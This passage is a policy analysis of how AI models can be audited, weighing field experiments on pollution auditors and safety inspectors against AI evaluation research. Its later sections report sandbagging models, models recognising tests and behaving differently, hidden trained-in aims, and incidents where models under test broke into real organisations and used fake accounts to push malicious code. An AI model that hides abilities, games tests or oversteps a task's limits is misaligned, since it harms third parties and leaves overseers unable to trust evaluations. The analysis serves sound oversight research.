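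| PIP implants | PIP | PIP | A certificate, then surgeons' reports of ruptures | Yes, but it inspected late |
| Stockbrokers before 1975 | Exchange members | Exchange members | Brokers' and exchanges' records | Yes, it could inspect brokers' books |
| INPO | All operators together | All operators together | INPO's reports | Yes, with inspectors at every plant |
| Ships | Shipowner | Shipowner | Certificates and port inspection records | Yes, ports can board and detain ships |
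| Electrical products | Manufacturer | Manufacturer | Audits of the laboratories | Yes, for products on sale |

In the more successful arrangements, the main difference was that public officials regularly did their own checks, without waiting for the private checker to report a problem. They could also act quickly on what they found. Payment alone can't explain why some arrangements worked better, because the industry paid the checker in every one of these cases. A legal right to test doesn't explain it either, since most of the agencies had one.

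### Why disasters are an unreliable guide

That comparison rests on seven cases, and the failures are well known because they led to public inquiries, which nobody holds when a company's engineer spots a fault and fixes it. Suppose companies do 90% of all safety checks and regulators do 10%, and both miss dangerous faults equally often. Nine out of ten disasters would still follow a check by a company, and a reader of the inquiries might wrongly conclude that delegation had caused them.

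The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure cites FAA data showing that four American manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification activities for their own aircraft in 2018. From 2010 to 2018, American airlines made more than ten million flights a year and had one passenger death in total. A fair assessment of delegation has to include those flights as well as the two crashes. The flights don't prove that delegation was safe, though, because many of the planes had older designs that the FAA had approved before it changed the system.

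Each failure also had several causes. Boeing was rushing to compete with a new Airbus plane. Before the Lion Air crash, a mechanic fitted a faulty second-hand sensor, and the crew of the previous flight didn't record how they had regained control. Better maintenance might have prevented that crash even if the FAA had learned nothing more about MCAS. PIP committed fraud, and a government inspector who announced every visit might have missed it too.

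Warnings look clearer in hindsight than they did at the time. The House investigators collected about 600,000 pages of records and already knew that MCAS, a flight-control system on the Boeing 737 MAX, had failed. An FAA engineer in 2016 would have had to pick it out from every other concern about the plane, most of which presumably turned out to be harmless. Requiring staff to report every concern could make the important one harder to find.

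To test how much it matters who chooses and pays pollution auditors, a team working with the environmental regulator in Gujarat, India, changed that arrangement for a randomly chosen group of factories and left it unchanged for similar ones.

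## Field experiments on auditors and inspectors

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, Gujarat's most polluting factories have had to hire an outside auditor, who visits three times a year, measures the pollution and reports to the state regulator. The regulator recertifies auditors every two years and can decertify any who file false reports, and a firm can't audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. But factories chose and paid their auditors, and they reported paying about 24,000 rupees (just under $500) for an audit. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of factory in the study, would have cost about 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

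Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to change these terms, and reported the results in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They studied all 473 factories that needed this kind of audit in two industrial regions. A lottery put 233 under new rules for 2009 and 2010, and the other 240 kept the old ones.

Under the new rules, the researchers picked each factory's auditor at random, and the factory had to accept the choice. A central fund paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per audit. Engineering colleges that never audited these factories made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the researchers also tied pay to accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings best matched the repeat readings earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the worst quarter earned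 35,000.

The researchers also had the colleges repeat some readings at factories still under the old rules, without warning the auditors. Auditors had reported that 93% of these factories were within the legal limit for soot and other airborne particles, but the repeat readings showed that 59% were over it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' figures fell just below the limit, where they would show compliance without looking suspiciously good.

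Across all pollutants, the study's estimates imply that auditors under the old rules reported about 15% of readings as over the limit, when about 44% were. Under the new rules they reported about 33%, when about 38% were. False reports of compliance therefore fell by about 80%, from 29% of readings to roughly 5%. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time and reported more honestly under the new ones, so better auditors can't explain the drop.

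About six months after the last audits, factories under the new rules also polluted less than the other group, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. A few extremely dirty factories in the other group account for part of that difference, and when the researchers capped the most extreme readings, it shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14. Nearly all the improvement came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed.

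The regulator's penalties probably explain this pattern. When inspectors found pollution more than ten times the limit, the regulator threatened to close the factory or cut off its electricity in over 70% of cases. When they found pollution below one and a half times the limit, it did so in less than 10%, so a factory slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest audit.

The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because every factory under the new rules got all four. Testing them separately would have required several groups, and there were too few factories for that. The researchers also doubted that some of the changes would work alone. If auditors earned more but nobody checked their readings, they could keep the extra money without doing better audits. If somebody checked the readings but factories still chose their auditors, auditors could still win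 business by being known as lenient. And an auditor assigned at random but paid too little couldn't afford to take the measurements.

There is weak evidence that the accuracy bonus helped. When it began in 2010, reported pollution under the new rules rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation relative to the other group. But this evidence relies on timing rather than random assignment, so something else that changed that year could have caused the rise. A legislature that copied only one part of these rules, such as paying AI auditors from a common fund, would have no good reason to expect an 80% fall in false reports.

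Roughly 30% of the factories filed no audit in a given year under both the old and new rules, even though the law allowed the regulator to close them for not filing. Some of these factories had shut down or said they were exempt. Under the old rules, the dirtiest factories seem to have been especially likely not to file. Choosing better auditors does little about companies that avoid being audited.

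The researchers tentatively estimated that the reform cost $1,300 per factory and produced benefits worth $7,300. They warned that the gains might shrink over time if, for example, the people repeating the readings began to collude with the auditors.

### Inspections at random and inspections by choice

The same four economists ran a second, concurrent experiment with Gujarat's regulator, this time on its own inspectors. They doubled the inspection rate for a randomly chosen group of factories and assigned the extra visits at random, but compliance rose only slightly (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018, *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*).

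*More Precise Regulation can Lower Pollution in India*, published in Microeconomic Insights, explains why. The extra visits caught many more factories that were moderately over the limit, but no additional factories that were over five or ten times the limit. Officials already knew about many of the worst polluters and visited them often. Since the regulator punished only the worst, an inspector could have visited an average factory every day without the factory ever paying a penalty. Most factories already had the equipment to cut their pollution, but the extra visits persuaded few of them to use it.

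When officials chose which factories to inspect, half the factories got fewer than one inspection a year, while those they expected to be dirtiest might get ten. Duflo and colleagues built a mathematical model of these choices and used the experiment to set its main values. In their simulations, inspections reduced pollution three times as much when officials chose the factories as when the same number of inspections were assigned at random.

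That figure is less certain than the experiment's direct result. The researchers compared factories that got extra random inspections with factories that didn't, but they never tested extra inspections of factories that officials chose. The model also assumes that officials choose targets to cut pollution as much as possible, which an official who wanted to protect a friend's factory would not do.

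Still, the finding is a good argument against a law that makes an AI agency inspect every developer equally often. If officials learn that one company is training an unusually capable model, they should be free to spend most of their time there. But the researchers also found that the regulator's information was poor, partly because it judged a year's pollution from a few visits of about half an hour each. An agency should therefore keep some random checks, which can uncover unsuspected problems and show whether officials are going easy on a favoured company.

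Random checks were part of a successful reform for auditors but did little when inspectors used them on factories. The most likely reason is that, from the second year, an auditor could lose pay for any inaccurate reading, while most factories could exceed the limit without serious consequences. An AI agency whose only penalty is very severe, such as banning a model, may hesitate to use it for anything short of a disaster, and developers will learn that smaller violations go unpunished. Smaller and more certain penalties would probably deter such violations better.

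### Safety inspections in American workplaces

Between 1996 and 2006, California's workplace-safety agency chose some firms in dangerous industries for inspection at random. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these firms with 409 similar firms that the agency hadn't inspected. Injuries fell by 9.4% in the inspected firms relative to the others, and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. The estimates are imprecise, and the true reductions could plausibly have been as small as 2% and 8%.

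Levine (2012) told a House subcommittee that the improvement seemed to last at least five years. The researchers measured injuries from insurance claims instead of companies' own injury logs because inspectors often make a company keep fuller records, so its logs can show more injuries even while the workplace is becoming safer. An AI agency would face the same problem if it judged its success by the number of incidents developers reported.

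The inspected firms were about as likely to survive as the others, and the researchers found no loss of jobs or sales. The jobs result is fairly reassuring, since the data are hard to reconcile with a fall of more than about 0.5%, but the sales result is much less so because the data are compatible with anything from an 8% fall to a 9% rise.

The California study is weaker evidence than a clinical trial, although Levine compared it to one. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Technical Notes for Research Synthesis* covers 27 studies of safety inspections and rates none as high-quality evidence of cause and effect. It rates five as moderate, including the California study. According to a separate department note on the paper, the inspection agency picked firms at random, but the researchers didn't have the list it picked from, so they had to find similar firms for comparison. Inspectors also had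 some freedom to skip firms that had been picked. The two groups had similar injury records beforehand, so inspections probably caused at least some of the improvement.

The same three researchers later studied a federal inspection programme that chose workplaces by a proper lottery. The study covered 13,251 workplaces, according to *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, a summary by Arnold Ventures, the philanthropy that supported the work. Over the year of the inspection and the next three, workplaces chosen by the lottery had 3% fewer injuries serious enough to keep someone off work. If inspections had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 7% of the time, so the result narrowly missed the usual 5% standard for statistical significance.

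That result is disappointing after California's, but it probably understates the effect of an inspection, because inspectors visited only about 80% of the chosen workplaces and also visited 24% of the others within three years. On the trial's estimate, each inspection cost the federal agency about $3,400 and prevented 0.8 serious injuries, which would be very good value.

Neither workplace study measured the effect of being subject to inspection. A firm may fix a dangerous machine because an inspector might come, and the firms in the comparison groups faced that possibility too. This deterrent effect could be larger than the effect of the visit itself.

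### A simulated market for AI tests

Nobody has run a comparable experiment on AI developers. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a computer simulation of six AI companies, an evaluator that publishes test scores, a regulator, news media, four kinds of funder and 51 groups of customers. In some runs, language models make the decisions for the companies, funders and regulator, and in others fixed rules do.

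The simulation gives each company's AI a score for six abilities, such as coding and safety. A benchmark (a standard test for comparing models) combines these scores using fixed weights, and customers have their own weights. Suppose an AI scores 0.9 for coding and 0.5 for safety. A benchmark that gives coding 80% of the weight and safety 20% would score it 0.82, but a customer who cares equally about both would value it at 0.70. The researchers studied this gap between the benchmark's score and the customer's valuation.

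When the evaluator kept a benchmark's questions and weights secret, the gap shrank on most benchmarks, which makes sense because a secret test is harder to game. The gap grew on a few because the hidden questions sometimes rewarded abilities that customers cared about less.

The simulation is much weaker evidence than the field experiments. The researchers chose the six abilities, set customers' needs by hand and assumed that a benchmark score is a weighted sum. They also built in benchmarks that gave reasoning and coding more weight than customers do, so some gap was bound to appear. They fairly call the simulation a "hypothesis generator rather than a predictor". It provides little evidence about pre-deployment powers because its regulator sees only public information, such as scores and incident reports, and can't inspect a company's model. Its main outcome is customer satisfaction, which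 could be high even for a model that was dangerous to everybody else.

### From hundreds of factories to a few developers

The Gujarat experiment is the best evidence here on who should choose and pay auditors, and the conflict of interest it addressed also exists in AI. But it covered hundreds of factories, and there may be only five frontier developers. Suppose Congress picked two of the five by lot and put them under new audit rules. There are ten possible pairs, so even if those two then had the best safety records, chance alone would produce that result one time in ten. No experiment of this kind with five companies could meet the usual 5% standard for statistical significance.

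An agency could randomise across tests instead of companies. If private verifiers ran 200 evaluations a year, officials could pick 40 at random and repeat them. Within a year or two, they would know roughly how often each verifier gave false reassurance. Random rechecking is probably the most useful practice to copy from Gujarat, and it doesn't require many developers.

Such an experiment would measure whether the verifiers' reports were accurate, but not whether they prevented disasters. In Gujarat the researchers could go back and measure the pollution, but if a catastrophe happens only once in several decades, or never, there is almost nothing to count. A fall in everyday incidents wouldn't show that disasters had become less likely either, because the causes of a chatbot's bad medical advice may have little to do with what would let a model help build a weapon.

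Less error is also tolerable when the possible harm is rare but very large. Even under Gujarat's new rules, auditors falsely reported about 5% of readings as compliant. That rate is acceptable for a factory, because an auditor will return in a few months and the mistake can be corrected. It would be far too high for publishing the weights of a model that could help someone start a pandemic, so such a release needs more than one independent check.

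Paying for accuracy is also harder in AI. Two competent people measuring the same chimney should get similar numbers, but two competent AI testers may honestly disagree because one found a better way to draw out a dangerous ability. A bonus for matching another tester's result would then punish the one who had found something important. The bonus would suit routine tests that others can repeat exactly, while open-ended searches for dangerous behaviour need a different reward, perhaps a payment for each serious problem found.

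Random assignment needs a good supply of auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year and 34 in the second, and more of them volunteered than the experiment needed. Engineering colleges could check the firms' work without competing with them for audits. If only a handful of organisations can test a frontier model properly, and some have to step aside because they've worked for the developer, there might be only one or two left to choose from. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business, which would suit AI. They also note that auditors in a small market may care more about their reputations, but that this hasn't kept reports reliable in the United States without public oversight.

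Payment from a common fund would be easier to copy, since it works with any number of auditors. Developers could pay a levy, and the agency could use it to pay the testers. This would remove one reason for leniency, though a tester who hoped for a job at the developer would still have a reason to be lenient.

None of these experiments tested a voluntary scheme. Gujarat's regulator could close a factory, and California's inspectors enforced binding safety rules, so the results don't show that better-paid or better-chosen auditors would restrain a developer that could decline to hire an IVO. The results also don't show that public auditors are better than private ones, since Gujarat's reform made private auditors much more honest.

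Simply comparing certified developers with uncertified ones wouldn't fill that gap, because the developers that seek certificates might be the careful ones, which would have had fewer accidents anyway. Levine raises the same problem with a voluntary federal programme for workplaces with good safety records. Its members have far fewer injuries than the average for their industries, but a below-average injury rate is a condition of joining and staying in.

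Repeating tests at random also requires access. The colleges in Gujarat could take samples at the same points in the factory as the auditors and use the same methods. Officials checking a verifier's work on an AI model would need the same version of the model and at least as much access to it as the verifier had.

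## Experiments on how much access a model tester needs

Outside testers usually have much less access to an AI model than its developer does. A statute that gives an agency the right to test a model therefore also has to specify how much access the agency gets.

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) made the first full case that a rigorous audit requires more than sending inputs and reading outputs. A dangerous answer shows that the danger is real, but a tester who finds none may have missed the input that would produce one, because testers can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. A developer that knows the test questions can also train the model to answer them well without fixing the underlying fault.

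With white-box access, a tester can calculate which changes to a prompt push the model most strongly towards a forbidden answer. The tester can also look for evidence inside the model. If an agency worries that a chatbot panders to its users' politics, even thousands of reassuring conversations wouldn't rule that out. But if nobody could work out from the model's internal activity whether a user was liberal or conservative, the model would have little to base the pandering on.

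Casper and colleagues also describe grey-box access, which reveals some internal information, such as the probability the model gave to each possible next word. They use the term "outside-the-box access" for access to the training data, the code and the results of the developer's own tests. Researchers who read through widely used training datasets found material related to child abuse that others had overlooked and that would have been hard to discover by questioning a model.

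However, Casper and colleagues surveyed techniques rather than giving testers different amounts of access and counting what each group found. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the necessary minimum and points out its advantages: it works on any kind of model, exposes fewer secrets, and shows how the system would behave in practice. The last advantage is important because a strange pattern inside a model matters only if it affects what the model does.

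### Searching for hidden aims

The best evidence comes from auditing games, in which one group trains a model with a secret problem and others try to find it. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to get high scores by exploiting flaws in the automated systems that graded its answers, and to hide that it was doing so. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) recounts that three of four teams discovered this objective. Those three could examine the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only query the model.

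This fits the argument for wider access, but it's weak evidence. If exactly one team was going to fail, there was a one-in-four chance that it would be the team with black-box access, even if access made no difference. The game also doesn't show how much the weights helped and how much the training data did, because the winning teams had both.

Sheshadri and colleagues ran a much larger version with an AI agent in place of the human teams. They trained each of 56 models to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and not to confess to it. The agent questioned a model and then made ten guesses about what was wrong with it. With an ordinary chat interface, it was right in 35.5% of its attempts.

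The most effective tool, a black-box one, raised the agent's success rate to 58%. A second AI wrote a varied set of opening passages, and the model under test continued them as plain text, outside the usual chat format. Tools that examined the model's internals did worse. One of them, meant to push the model towards honesty, cut the success rate to 22.3%, partly because the model reported faults it didn't have and the agent wasted time investigating them.

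These results suggest that more access doesn't always help, but they don't show that a customer's access is enough. The three best tools had the model continue raw text, write the user's side of a conversation, or finish an answer the tester had begun. Commercial services don't always allow this, so a law that gave an agency "API access" could exclude the methods that worked best.

The agent also failed to use some useful evidence. While it was investigating a model that cheated on programming problems, one of the white-box tools pointed to the format of programming tests, but the agent kept asking generic questions. It ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and a stronger investigator might do better with the same tools. But on the models that Sheshadri and colleagues had trained most thoroughly to keep their secret, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points. Nobody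 knows whether a future model with a dangerous aim would resemble these models or the ones trained less thoroughly.

### Models that hide what they can do

A model is sandbagging when it deliberately does badly on a test. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest between two small teams from the UK AI Security Institute and its partners. One team prepared five models. Two performed well only if the prompt contained a secret trigger, and otherwise imitated a weaker model. The other three did not sandbag, but the team gave two of them odd habits, such as switching languages, to confuse the testers.

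The testers had the models' weights and 160 person-hours, but at first they couldn't train the models. They classified one of the five models correctly. They suspected all three honest models and wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", which was one of the two sandbaggers. They had tried a method that looks for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. It gave better answers than reading transcripts did, but they didn't rely on it because it also raised false alarms.

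The testers then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models on a few correct answers. Cedar's scores jumped after training on a single example, and the testers caught it sandbagging. Their final score was still two out of five, slightly worse than guessing. They had run out of time before trying the method on the hacking task, where the second sandbagger was underperforming. Taylor and colleagues later found that the method would probably have caught that model too.

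Training on one correct answer to the task restored the full ability of both models that were sandbagging. It sometimes improved honest models too, so it was unreliable for detecting deceit. The result is more useful to a regulator, because an official deciding whether to allow a release mainly needs to know what the model can do, and it matters less whether the ability was hidden or just undeveloped.

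The examples had to come from the task itself, because training on other tasks didn't work. An agency checking whether a model could help with a biological weapon would therefore need an expert to write at least one correct answer, and would have to guard that answer carefully. The method may also work better on these artificial models, which have a secret trigger, than on a model that hides its ability in pursuit of its own goals, because that model might resist retraining.

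### Low scores and weak testing

Even with an honest model, a low score may only mean that the tester didn't try hard enough. Drawing out a model's best performance, called elicitation, may require writing better instructions, connecting the model to suitable software, or letting it try many times.

If a model finds a working attack on a computer system in 2% of attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%, in ten attempts and 87% in 100. A tester who made only ten attempts would probably report that the model can't do it. A criminal who can easily check whether an attack worked would readily run 100. An agency without enough computing power to do the same would underestimate the danger.

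A model's refusals cause a similar error, which testers can avoid by using a version of the model without safeguards. Testing that version also shows what a thief or a skilled user could do after getting past the safeguards.

The length of access also matters. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) finds that in one to three weeks, testers can often spot only the obvious problems. Testers in a hurry reuse existing tests and can't build new ones or repeat those that failed. Outside testers had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, while the EU's code of practice suggests at least 20 working days for most evaluations. Over a longer period, however, the developer may keep changing the model, so the version testers received on the first day may differ from the one the public gets.

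Charnock and colleagues suggest matching access to the size of the change. Black-box access might be enough for a minor update, grey-box access for a significant jump in ability, and white-box access for a leap. That would avoid a full inspection of every small release. But somebody has to judge the size of the jump before outside testing starts, when only the developer has results, so a right to test would work badly without a right to see those results.

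### Models that recognise a test

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, showed 12 models a mixture of transcripts from tests and from real use, and asked which were which. Given one transcript of each kind, the best model would rate the test as more test-like about 89% of the time and the weakest about 76%, compared with 50% for guessing. Within each company's closed models, the newest did best, so the problem of models recognising tests is likely to grow.

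A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about it unprompted. *SayDo* (2026), a study of models controlling robots, examined the reasoning models wrote during hazardous tasks. That reasoning mentioned a possible test in 19% of single-step tasks and 6% of longer ones. One model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, acted unsafely in 24% of the cases where it mentioned a possible test and 39% of the others. The suspicion may not have caused the difference, since the most blatant hazards might both look like tests and be easy to refuse. In one case, a model wrote that refusing might be the correct answer to a test, then went ahead with the task anyway.

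There is stronger evidence that recognising a test can change a model's behaviour. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) describes work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a testing organisation, in which a model's covert misbehaviour increased when researchers suppressed its reasoning about being in a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites findings that what a model has learned about tests may make it behave more safely even when it never mentions them, so reading its reasoning won't always reveal the problem.

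Good behaviour in an obvious test is therefore weak evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. Volkswagen's software posed the same problem, which researchers avoided by driving the cars on the road. For AI, the closest equivalent before release is internal deployment. If a developer's staff have used a model for months, the logs record what it did on real tasks, and an agency that could read them would depend less on artificial tests. With white-box access, testers could also suppress a model's recognition of a test and see whether its behaviour changes.

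### Matching access to the question

| Question | Minimum access | What testers could miss with less |
|---|---|---|
| Could the model help someone cause serious harm? | A version without safeguards, fine-tuning, ample computing power and several weeks | Abilities behind refusals, or ones that need good tools and many attempts |
| Do the safeguards hold? | The release version, plus a way to switch off each filter and see what it blocks | Which safeguard stopped an attack, and what would happen if it failed |
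| Is the model hiding ability? | Fine-tuning on correct answers to the same task | A strong model that imitates a weak one |
| Does it have hidden aims? | Raw text completion, unedited reasoning, internal activity and training data | Behaviour that appears only in particular situations |
| Does it behave differently outside tests? | Logs of real use, and the ability to alter internal activity | Good behaviour that depends on recognising the test |
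| Did the company release the version it submitted? | Renewed access after release, with a technical comparison | Late changes to the model or its filters |
| Does the company follow its own safety rules? | Decision records, staff interviews and records of computing use | Systems and training runs that the company never mentioned |

Fine-tuning here means further training on examples that the tester chooses. A law that gave an agency access to "the model" would let the company decide which version to provide. Testers need a version without safeguards to measure what the model can do, and a version with safeguards to measure whether they work, so the law should name both.

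Even full access to a model would not answer the last question in the table. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) warns that a developer has many systems, including research models and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. An auditor could correctly find that the flagship chatbot is safe and still miss the developer's most dangerous system.

They estimate, with a lot of uncertainty, that a black-box audit lasting weeks or a few months costs $300,000 to $600,000, and a deeper one lasting months costs $1 million or more. Those are small sums for a frontier developer, but CAISI's whole budget of $10 million would pay for only about ten of the deeper audits.

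### The security cost

Testers with more access can also leak more. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), published by the British defence think tank RUSI, rates the risks of each kind of access as low, medium or high. It rates permission to read a model's internals as a high risk for theft and accidental exposure. Permission to change them is the most dangerous overall, because somebody could remove the safeguards or plant a hidden flaw. Even ordinary queries carry a medium risk of theft, since a competitor can train a copy on the answers.

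Fine-tuning exposed Cedar, but it changes the model's internals, which creates a risk of tampering. That risk mainly concerns the model that the public will use. If testers retrain a separate copy on the developer's own servers, and the developer deletes it afterwards, the release version stays the same. A copy without safeguards would still be dangerous if stolen, so the developer would have to protect it at least as well as the original.

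The ratings are judgements based on workshops and consultations with 39 experts, and Hurel and colleagues say that some of the threats are hypothetical. Google supported the project, which covered private testers but not government regulators. Few of the real incidents it describes involved testers. The most relevant is the leak of Meta's LLaMA after Meta gave the weights to outside researchers. The leak is a good reason not to send weights to testers, but they can work on a model without receiving a copy of it.

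Casper and colleagues suggest doing this through a remote interface, which would run the testers' experiments on the developer's servers and return the results. Testers could also work in a secure room at the company, much as international inspectors visit nuclear facilities. Hurel and colleagues would add background checks, recorded sessions and passwords that expire automatically. Casper and colleagues argue that the developer's own employees may be a greater risk than the testers, since AI companies regularly recruit from one another.

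A secure room also has to hide the tests from the developer, which could otherwise train its next model to pass them. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried specialised hardware that protects the model from the tester and the test from the developer, but *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that they had used it only on small systems that weren't in commercial use. For a frontier model, a room at the company with the agency's own locked-down computers is probably more practical for now.

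In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) argue for public involvement in the deepest tests. The security problem strengthens their case, because fewer organisations would then handle the most sensitive material. They estimate that a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of public staff to audit AI.

Security is therefore a reason to control how testers get access, but a weak reason to refuse it. A law could let a developer object to a particular request and have an independent official settle the dispute quickly. It could also pause the review period until the developer provides the access, as merger law does, so that the developer gains nothing by arguing.

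### What full access can't yet establish

Researchers can't read a frontier model's aims from its weights. They have worked out in detail how some networks perform simple tasks, but Casper and colleagues describe doing the same for large models as an unsolved problem. Taylor and colleagues' testers had the weights and were later allowed to train the models, but they still couldn't reliably tell which models were deliberately underperforming on tests.

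Testers also can't yet rule out deliberate deception by a company. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes a level of checking that would detect even fairly small hidden training runs, using tamper-evident records, short-notice inspections and tests of the computer chips. In January 2026 Brundage and his co-authors judged this infeasible, though they thought it might be possible by late 2027 if serious investment began soon. The level below it, with white-box access and continuous monitoring over several years, seemed very difficult to them.

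Deep access is thus much better for finding out what a model can do than for proving what it won't do. If the law let an agency stop a release only after proving that the model had a dangerous aim, a model that hid such an aim well would still be released. If the law instead required developers to prove that their models had no dangerous aim, they couldn't release any models.

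## What voluntary testing of AI models has and has not achieved

No British or American statute yet requires developers to let the government test a model before release. Almost all tests so far have therefore been voluntary, and they mainly show what testers can do when a developer cooperates.

### Who agreed to what

The US government signed its first testing agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, according to MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026. Meta wasn't part of either round.

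CAISI's total of more than 40 evaluations comes from NIST's announcement of the May agreements, and it may include some done after a model's release. NIST describes tests of models before the public gets them, "as well as post-deployment assessment and other research", and then says that CAISI has completed more than 40 "such evaluations". The total is also of evaluations rather than models, so several tests of one model could count separately.

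If the count starts in August 2024, CAISI completed about two evaluations a month, which is a lot for such a small unit. But NIST names none of the models and gives no results. It mentions "voluntary product improvements" without describing any, so outsiders cannot tell how many dangerous faults CAISI found or whether any release changed because of them.

UK AISI receives early access to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to the law firm TLT (2026), and it had tested more than 30 models by the end of 2025. Most of the leading developers promised at a summit in Seoul in 2024 to assess severe risks before deployment and to be open with governments about how they did it. Google gave UK AISI access to Gemini 2.5 Pro only after releasing the model in March 2025. Sixty British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its promise, but they could do little more because the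 promise carried no penalty.

### Faults that testers found

The best evidence that voluntary testing makes products safer comes from security flaws that testers found and companies fixed. In 2025, according to OpenAI, CAISI found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that uses a web browser on its user's behalf. Together, the flaws would have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites. OpenAI fixed them within one business day, but the product had already launched when CAISI found them.

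UK AISI started testing earlier with Anthropic, on prototypes of the filters that stop the company's models from helping with weapons. The institute found a way to disguise forbidden requests so that they reliably got past these prototypes, and Anthropic says it redesigned the filters instead of only blocking that method.

In these cases the company wanted to know about the flaw and could fix it without giving up much, so they are weak evidence of what a company would do if the fix meant postponing a launch by three months.

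In August 2026 UK AISI reported a more alarming result from a test of Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model. The institute had asked the model to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. It had left internet access on, as it usually did then, and the model ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic puts on its general-release models. In 9 of 43 runs, the model's actions affected real people and organisations outside the exercise, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes one case in which the model used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code.

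The institute has since stopped leaving internet access on by default, so the test exposed a weakness in the tester's methods as well as in the model. Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum reports that UK AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether this is because of better training or greater awareness of being tested. The answer matters for deciding whether to release the next model, a decision Anthropic currently makes regardless of who is right.

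Companies can also find faults while preparing for outside scrutiny. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which its models had reached the real internet during hacking tests, and disclosed three break-ins at real organisations. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, an American non-profit that tests AI agents, it noticed a batch that its search had missed. The batch contained a fourth break-in, which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had committed in January, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The company then widened its search to 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

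METR reviewed Anthropic's safety arguments about Opus 4.6 in March and May, when neither organisation knew about the January break-in. A right to search the logs might have helped, but a duty to report incidents wouldn't have, because Anthropic didn't know it had an incident to report.

### Ten working days

Before Anthropic released Mythos 5, METR ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's tests. METR therefore couldn't set an upper limit on the model's abilities, because a set of tasks can establish one only if the model fails enough of them. METR (2026) judged that the model probably couldn't fully automate research projects lasting several weeks, but wrote that a more confident answer would need more time, more tests and more information from Anthropic.

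To its credit, METR (2026) disclosed how it assessed Mythos 5.1. It had ten working days of API access with the model's reasoning visible, half the time the EU's code of practice suggests for most evaluations. It relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. Anthropic could also review and edit the summary before METR signed it off.

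Developers have also voluntarily given testers access that a law covering only public releases would not. In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test their best internal models and read the models' raw reasoning. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers this pilot study of whether AI agents inside these companies could start operating outside their developers' control.

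### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In August 2026 Anthropic published a 186-page report on the catastrophic risks from its models as of 15 July. It covered Mythos 5 and "Model 2", which the company used only internally and considered slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5. Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment, in which a model pursues aims that its developer didn't intend, from "very low" to "low", according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

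Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) calls the risk "low" for several reasons. Anthropic claims that its models probably lack strong covert capabilities, and that the misalignment it knows about is unlikely to do much harm. It considers severe hidden misalignment across a model's whole behaviour very unlikely, based partly on its experience with earlier models and partly on its tests. If such misalignment did exist, Anthropic thinks its safeguards, including monitoring of internal use, would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. It admits that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

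METR assessed this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published on 20 October. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, which contained examples that the public version left out. They call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to redact any part of the review or veto it entirely, but did neither. The reviewers made minor changes after the company commented, but did not alter their conclusions.

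The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to the company's training and safeguards. Training that keeps one model safe might also work on its successor, but an argument that relies on a model's limited capabilities no longer holds once the developer builds a stronger one. Anthropic had already followed Mythos 5 with Mythos 5.1 by the time the review came out.

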